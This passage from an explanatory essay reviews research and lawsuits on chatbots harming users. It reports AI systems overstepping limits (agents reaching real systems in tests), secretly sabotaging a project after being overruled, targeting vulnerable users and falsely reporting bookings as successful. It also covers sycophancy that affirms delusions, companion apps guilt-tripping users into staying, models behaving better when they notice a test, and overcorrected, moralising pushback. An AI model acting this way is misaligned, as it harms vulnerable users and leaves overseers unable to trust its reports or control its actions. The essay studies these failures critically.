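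The essay is useful as a collection of cases, but its method can't show how common they are or what caused them. Lopez searched for striking posts, and people who had a similar conversation and dismissed it had no reason to post about it. Readers usually can't see what the user asked for earlier or tell which passages the user wrote. Some users may have already held these beliefs and found a chatbot that went along with them. A text can also spread without anything planning its spread, as chain letters do. The lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas makes a more direct allegation, that a chatbot sent him on real-world missions.

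### Whether agents still need people

GPT-4 needed a human worker in 2023 partly because it couldn't process images. Today's leading models can, and agents may also have an email account, a means of payment and permission to change software, so they can do many things that used to require a human helper.

An alignment assessment by Anthropic examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told to break into a practice target and that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. When one model needed an email account, it found a free service and registered by itself. Anthropic's summary doesn't describe any of the models trying to persuade anyone to help. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also disclosed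 models reaching real systems during testing.

These incidents show that agents can do real harm without persuading anyone, but they don't show that agents prefer to work that way. The agents' assigned task was to attack computers, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing anything beyond it. When the company later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases, it began by looking for signs of internet access. That is a sensible way to find break-ins, but it could easily miss a model that was manipulating a colleague.

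The simulations by Lynch and colleagues give a better idea of how agents switch between acting directly and working through people. Atlas tried to contact the auditors directly, and turned to Jenny only when it couldn't. In another simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro learned that the project lead had overruled its objection to an experiment. It then directly interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them secretly. Most other models interfered less often, and nearly always told the team when they did. Both agents switched approaches when one was blocked, which fits the theoretical expectation that a misaligned AI would turn to people mainly when it needed somebody's consent.

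Giving agents more access should therefore reduce the number of people they need to influence, but it may increase the pressure on those they still need. If a company lets an agent handle purchases but requires a manager to approve any above $1,000, the agent no longer needs the purchasing clerk but has a new reason to influence the manager. The manager might also approve dozens of honest requests a day, so a bad one would not have to be very persuasive to get through.

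None of these tests fairly compared persuading a person with exploiting a software flaw. A fair comparison would offer the same agent both ways to reach a forbidden file, such as a clerk who could grant access and a software permission set too loosely. Researchers could then vary the difficulty of each and record which the agent tried first.

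## How training teaches chatbots to agree with vulnerable users

Many users campaigned to keep GPT-4o because its training had rewarded answers that people liked. The same kind of training can lead a chatbot to agree with users who would be better off hearing an objection. Researchers call this **sycophancy**, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against the users' interests. It can arise when developers turn people's ratings into a score and train the chatbot to raise that score.

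### From ratings to a reward model

Suppose a user writes, "My sister hasn't phoned for a week, so she must hate me." The chatbot could agree and say the sister sounds cruel, or it could point out that a week isn't long and suggest phoning her. Developers ask a rater which answer is better, and collect many thousands of these judgments.

People can't rate everything a chatbot will ever write, so developers train a reward model to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely raters are to prefer one answer to the other. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the formula is:

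chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two answers have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that raters prefer either one. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its score must be higher than the other's by about 0.41, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4.

The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its usual objective is to maximise:

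average reward − λ × drift from the starting model

Developers measure drift by dividing the trained model's probability of giving an answer by the starting model's, taking the logarithm, and averaging the result over the trained model's answers. They penalise drift because the reward model is only a rough guide, and a chatbot that drifted far might produce strange answers that score well but nobody would want. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

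Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this objective does to agreement. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the two answers about the sister are the only ones possible, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^(1/λ). Suppose the chatbot agreed 30% of the time before training:

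| Size of the penalty (λ) | How often the chatbot agrees after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 96% |

The raters in this example have only a mild preference for agreement, and choose the objection 40% of the time. With the smallest penalty, the chatbot objects just 4% of the time. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a chatbot that almost always agrees.

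Training on human ratings can also make a chatbot agree less, if raters on average prefer replies that correct the user. Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. They had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and correction on the rest. When they picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. However, factual questions are a poor test of how a chatbot would respond to someone in distress.

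Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer. They haven't tested this, but users do rate answers to their own messages when a chatbot has a thumbs-up button. They also press it within seconds, long before they find out whether the advice was any good.

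### Learning which users reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model trained on user feedback can learn to single out the few users who reward harmful answers. The researchers further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other AI models.

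In one setting, simulated users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, for example about a temptation to use drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to encourage them while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. This happened even without information that these users were gullible, as long as something else in their background set them apart.

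A calculation with invented ratings shows why training can teach a chatbot to agree with vulnerable users. Suppose that 98% of users rate honest answers at 0.7. The other 2% rate honest answers at 0.5 and harmful validation at 0.9.

- If the model is honest with everyone, its average rating is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.696.
- If it validates only the 2%, its average rating is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704.

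A model that can tell the two groups apart gains only 0.008 by validating vulnerable users, yet it fails every one of them. If it couldn't tell the groups apart and validated everyone, it would lose far more than it gained, assuming that the other users dislike validation.

A model can learn this behavior even though the average gain is tiny, because the formula for RLHF applies to each message separately. For a vulnerable user's message, the gap in ratings is 0.4, however rare such users are. The model sees fewer examples when they are rarer, but in the experiment 2% of users was enough.

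Tests based on averages barely detect the problem. A model that fails all of the 2% and nobody else passes 98% of randomly chosen conversations, and so does a model that fails everyone 2% of the time. Comparing user ratings would work no better. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, a company would need about 22,000 users in each group to reliably detect a difference of 0.008, and that difference would favour the harmful model.

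Williams and colleagues found that standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language can miss this harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse on these tests than the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot tried to book tickets and the booking system failed. A chatbot trained without the filter learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, whereas one trained with it learned to talk them out of the trip, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

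The users in these experiments were simulated, so nobody was harmed. The researchers chose the 2% as a setting, not as an estimate of how many real users would reward harmful answers. They do, however, cite a study of real raters in which RLHF made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. Shapira and colleagues have since explained why training would amplify whatever bias the feedback contains.

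### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked good when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This early assessment doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

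The update passed OpenAI's pre-release tests because none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect when a model agrees with them. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive metrics.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began withdrawing the update, a process that took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy and said such problems could now block a release.

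The update made GPT-4o more sycophantic in general, so many people could notice the change, which probably helped OpenAI catch it within days. If it had affected only the users most inclined to reward it, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, most people would have had no reason to complain.

### Long conversations, memory and role-play

Someone in crisis may talk to a chatbot for weeks, while many safety tests last only a few messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) notes that newer tests often use five exchanges, but harmful conversations can run to hundreds. Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on, as OpenAI has acknowledged about its own models.

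Chatbots probably keep agreeing partly because a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. After 30 replies that treat a belief as true, another one fits the pattern. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), models correctly criticised delusional claims when shown them in isolation, but affirmed the same claims in conversation. Instructing the models to be honest made them push back, but they were agreeing again within a few turns. Luthra thinks the earlier agreement outweighed the correction, but hasn't tested that explanation. The study was also small and mostly used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

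Memory can carry sycophancy from one conversation to the next. If a chatbot's memory describes the user as "the only one who sees the truth", a new chat may start where the last one ended. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

Memory can also protect people, because a question that looks harmless on its own may be a warning sign if the user described a crisis the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry such information between chats for a limited time. This protection depends on the chatbot remembering warning signs, not only the user's beliefs.

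Role-play makes it harder to apply safeguards, because a chatbot playing a devoted partner is supposed to stay in character. Breaking off to recommend a doctor may look like a failure to do what the user asked. It can also be unclear whether a character's despair is fictional or the user's own. In response, Anthropic uses a small model to scan chats on its website for signs of suicide risk, including in fictional scenes, and shows a banner with sources of help. OpenAI trains its newest models not to take part in romantic role-play with users under 18.

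### Companion apps that press users to stay

A company that makes money from advertisements or subscriptions has a reason to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye.

The researchers first checked that people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. They then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

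The companion responded with emotional manipulation in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The companion on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did. Common tactics were complaining that the user was leaving too soon and suggesting that the chatbot would suffer alone. Some companions acted out holding the user back.

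An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether such messages work. Each participant talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, after which the participant could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
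| Hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complaint that the user was leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Plea that it needed the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement. The ratio is that large partly because people sent almost no messages after an ordinary goodbye. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or to object, and the researchers found no sign that they were enjoying themselves. About three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

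The participants had talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes. Guilt didn't explain why they stayed, but the researchers had expected it to matter more in a closer relationship, so the pleas might work better on someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year. The pleas might also drive people away, since manipulative farewells in a later experiment made participants more likely to say they would stop using the app.

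The tests of the apps can't show why the companions behaved this way. A developer may have told them to, training may have rewarded longer chats, or the companions may have imitated clingy fictional characters. The effect on a user trying to get to bed is the same in each case. The behaviour appeared after only four exchanges, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

### Tests with simulated users in crisis or delusion

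Researchers usually test how chatbots treat people in crisis by having one AI model play the user and another grade the replies, so that no one is endangered. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), one simulated user has depression and tries to get the chatbot to agree that nothing will improve, without saying that it wants agreement. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a test with 16 conversations of 12 turns each. The test scores whether a chatbot confirms a delusion, helps with something harmful or suggests getting help.

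*DelusionEval* (2026) reports that many models confirmed delusions in one of the first tests, and that every model tested did so in another. Developers have since reported large improvements on their own tests. The table shows how often models responded as their developers wanted in difficult conversations.

| Developer's test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: psychosis, mania and other mental health symptoms | GPT-5, August 2025: 27% | GPT-5, October 2025: 92% |
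| OpenAI: suicide and self-harm | GPT-5, August 2025: 77% | GPT-5, October 2025: 91% |
| OpenAI: emotional reliance on the chatbot | GPT-5, August 2025: 50% | GPT-5, October 2025: 97% |
| Anthropic: suicide and self-harm, over several turns | Claude Opus 4.1: 56% | Claude Opus 4.5: 86% |
| Anthropic: recovering after an older model's replies about suicide or self-harm | Claude Opus 4.1: 36% | Claude Opus 4.5: 91% |

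The OpenAI figures come from *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company chose cases likely to produce bad answers, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. If developers choose cases because an existing model failed them, a new model will also tend to look better than it would on a fresh set.

Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, finding 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so the right answer isn't always obvious.

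In 2026, OpenAI reported further progress, this time on danger that emerges gradually. It said in May that updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in cases spread over several chats on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could mean going from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where no single message reveals the danger, and in tests of self-harm and emotional reliance among teenagers.

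Anthropic's progress has been less even. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by changing the instructions the models receive on its own website. Other companies' apps that use the same models wouldn't necessarily include those instructions.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) also found that several leading chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still couldn't safely deal with the full range of mental health conditions in teenagers. In March 2026, the organization reported that Claude offered crisis resources when testers using teenage accounts signalled a crisis, and kept to its position when they pushed back.

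No single test covers both the 2025 models and the latest ones, so we can't tell exactly how much safer chatbots have become. Judging by these results, today's leading models probably handle an obvious crisis better than GPT-4o did in early 2025. Agreement that builds up over time seems harder to fix.

Anthropic's results from December 2025 suggest that training a chatbot to be less sycophantic can make it push back too much. Anthropic gave newer models older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic and checked whether they changed course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately only 10% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, but testers sometimes found this excessive. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to sound discouraging or moralising.

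A chatbot that disagrees with everything, or that ends the conversation as soon as suicide comes up, would not help a person in crisis. Morrin compares ending the conversation to a therapist walking out of the room, and notes that abruptly ending psychotherapy is associated with worse outcomes. Tests therefore need to count needless refusals as failures too, as Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends.

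### What simulated users cannot show

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot will confirm a delusion, but not how this affects a real person's beliefs or sleep. Morrin warns that even with real people, a transcript is a poor guide to their state of mind. Two people can write much the same thing while one is calm and the other is in danger, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

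Simulated users may also behave in ways that real people wouldn't. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), one finally agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and later in hospital, while apparently still typing to ChatGPT-5. The chatbot responded positively throughout, which shows that it had a weak grasp of what was happening.

Researchers have tried to make the simulations more lifelike. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology checked whether simulated messages expressed the intended distress and delusions. But they saw each message in isolation, so they couldn't judge whether the whole conversation was plausible. *AI Psychosis* (2026) based its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts, but what those people write in public may differ from what they would tell a chatbot in private.

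Months of chatbot use are also difficult to simulate. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 14,256 simulated histories of 60 sessions each, two-thirds of them with a crisis after the 30th session. This is much closer to months of use than a 12-turn test is, but the simulated user doesn't go to work or stop seeing friends between sessions unless the researchers write that in.

As in the blackmail tests, a model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions that it might be in a test much more often than earlier models did. The failure rates are also weak evidence of how often real conversations go wrong, because researchers instruct many simulated users to seek harmful agreement.

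Morrin proposes following real people instead. After a short, supervised conversation, researchers could ask participants how certain they were of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how much they wanted to keep chatting, and then record how they slept. With patients' consent, clinicians could also link chat transcripts to health records to see what happened to people afterward.

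## Deaths linked to chatbots and the court cases about them

Much of the evidence on what happens to people who confide in a chatbot for months comes from cases in which the person died and relatives, police or journalists then read the messages. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and several of the people described here had been ill or in distress for some time. Anyone thinking about suicide can get help from a crisis line, such as 988 by phone or text in the United States.

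### The first cases: Chai and Character.AI

In March 2023, Belgian media reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had spent six weeks confiding in a chatbot called Eliza on the companion app Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow gave journalists the chat logs, which reportedly show the chatbot going along with his idea that he could sacrifice himself in exchange for AI saving the planet. She believes he would still be alive without those conversations.

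The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot wrote. The widow knew her husband well, but no court has examined her belief about what would have happened without the chatbot. Chai's founder acknowledged the death, and the company added a message offering help when a conversation turned to suicide. Journalists who tested the app afterwards could still get harmful answers.

The first American lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, she said that the chatbots had groomed him sexually, that one had claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist,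 and that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human.

The court record includes his last exchange with the character, in which they wrote about him coming home to her and neither mentioned death. Garcia alleges that the chatbot was urging him on, but those lines alone could pass for ordinary role-play. In an earlier exchange that The New York Times published, the same character had told him not to hurt himself. The chatbot could apparently respond to an explicit statement but miss a veiled one, even though the earlier conversation showed what the veiled one meant.

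His parents had noticed problems with his mental health and behaviour, and had taken away his phone five days before he died. Character.AI said it had safety features to protect minors, including measures against conversations about self-harm (Claims Journal, 2025). Google said it was "entirely separate" from Character.AI and hadn't designed or managed the app.

Garcia told the senators that she still hadn't been allowed to see her son's final words, because the company claimed they were trade secrets. Her lawyers had read them. In cases like this, the company often holds the most complete record of what happened, and the family may have to sue to get it.

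### Adam Raine and the hundred referrals

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents say that by November he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, using the chat logs as evidence.

His parents allege that ChatGPT at first encouraged him to think positively, but from January 2025 gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his family, telling him that his brother knew only the side of him that he let people see. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something in view that would alert his family to his plans, it allegedly advised him not to. His parents say that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm,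 and that nobody at the company acted.

OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. It replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that:

- He had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT.
- He had looked for information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform.
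- He had got around ChatGPT's warnings by saying that he was creating a fictional character.
- He had told ChatGPT that he had asked people in his life for help and they had ignored him.
- He had broken the terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm.

The hundred referrals and the alleged discouragement could both have happened. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line one day and advise a boy not to tell his mother the next, and the second message may matter more because it responds to something he was about to do. The order and wording of the messages would help to settle the dispute, especially at the points where he considered telling someone. OpenAI says that his parents quoted selectively, and it has given the court fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't yet check.

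His parents also accuse OpenAI of removing a rule that had made ChatGPT end conversations about suicide. If OpenAI did remove it, that was not obviously careless, since Morrin's comparison with a therapist who walks out of the room is an argument against such a rule. A better complaint is that the company kept the conversation going without making sure it was safe to continue. The defence based on the terms of use seems weak, because a rule against using a product while suicidal does little to protect suicidal people.

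### Two cases involving delusions

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut and then died by suicide. He believed she was spying on him and trying to poison him. Her estate blames her death on his conversations with a chatbot, in which she took no part.

Soelberg had posted videos of his conversations with ChatGPT on Instagram and YouTube, so some of its messages were public. It wrote that his risk of being delusional was close to zero. It accepted his claim that his mother had tried to drug him through his car's air vents, and it agreed that a Chinese restaurant receipt contained hidden symbols connected with her and a demon. These messages fit the definition of a delusional spiral, in which a user and a chatbot each reinforce a false belief expressed in the other's messages.

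The bank that administers Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had built his suspicions into a world of conspiracies against him. The published conversations don't show him discussing plans to kill his mother or himself, and the estate says that OpenAI refused to hand over the rest. Police reports since 2018 had described heavy drinking, suicide threats and suicide attempts, so he had serious problems long before he used a chatbot.

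OpenAI said ChatGPT had encouraged him to contact outside professionals. In the published chats, however, ChatGPT suggested contacting emergency services about his claim that someone had poisoned him. This was a referral, but it also treated the delusion as true.

The most dramatic allegations concern Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide at 36 in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. His father alleges that Gemini convinced him that it was his conscious AI wife, that he had to free it, and that federal agents were pursuing him. It allegedly sent him on missions, including one near Miami airport in which he was to intercept a truck and cause an accident that would have killed people. He drove there, according to the suit, but no truck came, and nobody else was hurt.

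Google responded that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. If the allegations are accurate, a chatbot got a man to travel to a real place and prepare for violence, which goes far beyond signing petitions or making small donations, as people did in the persuasion experiments. But no court has tested the allegations, and the public has seen only parts of the conversations. It is also unclear whether Gemini invented the missions or Gavalas supplied the plot and Gemini filled in the details.

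### Four recurring features and the cases that lack them

Four features recur in these accounts. **Secrecy** means people close to the user didn't know what was happening. **Displacement** means the chatbot took the place of other people in the user's life. **Validation** means the chatbot agreed with beliefs or feelings that were harming the user. **Failed escalation** means signs of danger appeared in the conversation but didn't lead to help from a person.

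| Case | Secrecy | Displacement | Validation | Failed escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian user of Chai | Not prominent in reports | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Sewell Setzer | His parents didn't know about the relationship | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged |
| Adam Raine | Alleged, with the chatbot's encouragement | Alleged | Alleged | Disputed, since OpenAI cites over 100 referrals |
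| Suzanne Adams and her son | Absent, since he posted the chats online | Alleged | Visible in his videos | Disputed |
| Jonathan Gavalas | Alleged, as part of the missions | Alleged | Alleged | Disputed, since Google cites many referrals |

Some of the similarity comes from the lawyers. Two organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, sued Character.AI over Setzer's death and filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. Their request to have the OpenAI suits heard together is attached to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). It lists the same alleged design faults for all the cases:

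- a memory that stores intimate details
- human-like mannerisms
- sycophancy
- pressure to continue the conversation
- constant availability, which can displace human relationships

Lawyers trying to show that a product is defective have good reason to look for these features and to describe them in similar words. The cases are also selected by their outcome. Many people may have had secretive, flattering and absorbing relationships with a chatbot without coming to harm, and their families had no reason to sue. The recurring features are therefore worth studying, but they don't yet show what makes a conversation dangerous.

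Other deaths lack one or more of these features. A 29-year-old American woman who died in February 2025 had talked for months to a ChatGPT persona that acted as her therapist. It told her to seek more help rather than simply validating her, but it had no way to alert anyone. Her parents discovered the conversations five months after her death. A 76-year-old man died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman. He wasn't suicidal, and his family knew about the trip and tried to stop him.

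Some cases hardly involve a relationship with the chatbot. The parents of a woman in Seattle who died of a seizure allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication and wrote her a plan for doing so. Bad medical advice can be fatal even if the user feels no attachment to its source. Indian police said that two young women who died by suicide in March 2026 had used ChatGPT to look up information, as they might have used a search engine.

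Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, died by suicide in April 2026. Unlike many of the others who died, he had no history of mental illness, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family. It also says a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The family alleges that ChatGPT led him into conversations about suffering and death without being prompted. His father said in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) that "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions.

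The word count is weak evidence, because anyone discussing ancient philosophy with a chatbot would see those words often. The lack of a known history of illness matters more. If that report is accurate, a company can't protect everyone by looking for users who already seem unwell. But families and police can miss an illness that a teenager hides, and this account comes from one side of a lawsuit.

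### What a chat log can prove

A complete log can show the order of events, for example that a user described a plan only after the chatbot had replied in a certain way. It can also show that the company's software flagged the danger, if the company recorded the warnings.

A chat log can't show that the person would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently or not existed, because three different situations could produce similar logs. The person might have already decided to die and looked for a chatbot that agreed, in which case the worst messages would be partly a result of the crisis. The chatbot might have delayed the death by giving the person somewhere to talk, or it might have turned a passing thought into a plan.

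A chatbot's influence is easier to believe if the person was about to confide in a parent and dropped the idea after the chatbot advised against it than if the person had been isolated for years. Investigators can also compare messages sent before and after a change to the model, but they still need information from outside the chat, such as medical records and friends' memories.

Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's fault more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 1,000 people in a certain kind of crisis die within a year without a harmful chatbot, and 3 in 1,000 die with one. If the chatbot prevents no deaths, it causes one of the three. Without further evidence, each of the three families could show only a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused the death, and all three would lose their cases.

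The chance that the chatbot caused the death in such a case is 1 − 1/R, where R is the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it. This chance is over 50% only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk. A product could therefore cause many deaths even though no family could prove its own case from statistics alone. That is why the individual messages matter so much in court, and a failed lawsuit wouldn't show that a chatbot was safe.

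### Whether a suicide breaks the chain of causation

Even if a person would not have died without the chatbot, a court must decide whether its maker is legally responsible. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. They have made exceptions where the defendant had a duty to look after the person, as a hospital or prison does, or had caused the state of mind that led to the death. Many courts now also ask whether the death was foreseeable.

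The families say the suicides were foreseeable. According to Tech Justice Law, Garcia argues that her son's suicide was the predictable result of months of manipulation by Character.AI's characters. In the Raine case, the parents can point to messages in which their son directly described his suicidal thoughts, and to alleged warnings from OpenAI's own software. If the software did flag the risk, it is hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

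Foreseeability is harder to prove when a user harms someone else. Adams's estate has to explain why OpenAI should have expected a paranoid user to kill a particular person, although the published chats contain no such plan. OpenAI has already argued in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

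OpenAI's point that Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT is relevant, but it isn't a complete defence. A defendant can be liable for a harm even if their wrongdoing was only one of several causes, and the law generally holds wrongdoers responsible even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. Someone who carelessly pushes a man with brittle bones is responsible for the fracture, even if a stronger man would only have been bruised. Raine's parents would still have to show that ChatGPT made things worse. His earlier suicidal thoughts make that harder to prove, but they also support the argument that he needed more protection.

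### Product, service or speech

Many of the families rely on strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. But the rule developed for physical objects such as cars and water heaters. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), courts have typically treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. If they don't, families can still sue for negligence, but must show that the company was careless.

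The companies also argue that a chatbot's messages are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In a filing quoted by George Mason University (2026), Character.AI's lawyers compared Garcia's suit with earlier ones over music, films, television and video games. They said courts had consistently dismissed such suits, including some over the suicide of a minor, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. In 1988, for example, a California appeals court rejected a claim by parents whose son had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne.

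A song is the same for every listener, though, and Osbourne didn't know who was listening. A chatbot replies to what one person has just written, and may remember what that person wrote last week, so the comparison is weaker when the user has mentioned suicide. But interactivity alone doesn't remove the protection, because the US Supreme Court has held that video games are protected speech.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled on Character.AI's and Google's requests to dismiss Garcia's suit. At this stage, a judge has to assume that the facts in the complaint are true and ask only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to the death. Her ruling, which Garcia attached to the Senate testimony, let most of the case go ahead:

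- **Speech.** Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the lawyers hadn't explained why words assembled by a language model express anything.
- **Product liability.** Garcia could treat the app as a product where she complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not where she complained about the ideas in the conversations.
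- **Negligence.** Garcia had adequately alleged that by releasing the app the companies created a foreseeable risk which they could control, and that they had failed to warn of its dangers.
- **Google.** The suit against Google could continue, on the grounds that it had allegedly supplied part of the product and knowingly helped Character.AI to distribute it.

Conway dismissed Garcia's claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She put off deciding whether the founders could be sued in Florida.

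Goldman, a law professor, criticises the ruling in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calling it plainly wrong to doubt that words strung together are speech. He thinks the real difficulty is identifying the speaker, and says the companies brought this on themselves by relying on the rights of listeners. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, makes a similar complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, describing Conway's analysis as cursory.

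Goldman also rejects the distinction between an app's design and its ideas, arguing that nobody can describe a defect in the app without describing what the app does. This is too strong for some features, since a company can check a user's age or provide a button to report a message without changing what the chatbot writes. But the objection works well against claims about sycophancy, which results from design decisions about training but can only be fixed by changing what the chatbot says. Several of the design faults alleged against OpenAI are of this kind, so a court that adopted Conway's distinction would still have to decide whether they count as design or ideas.

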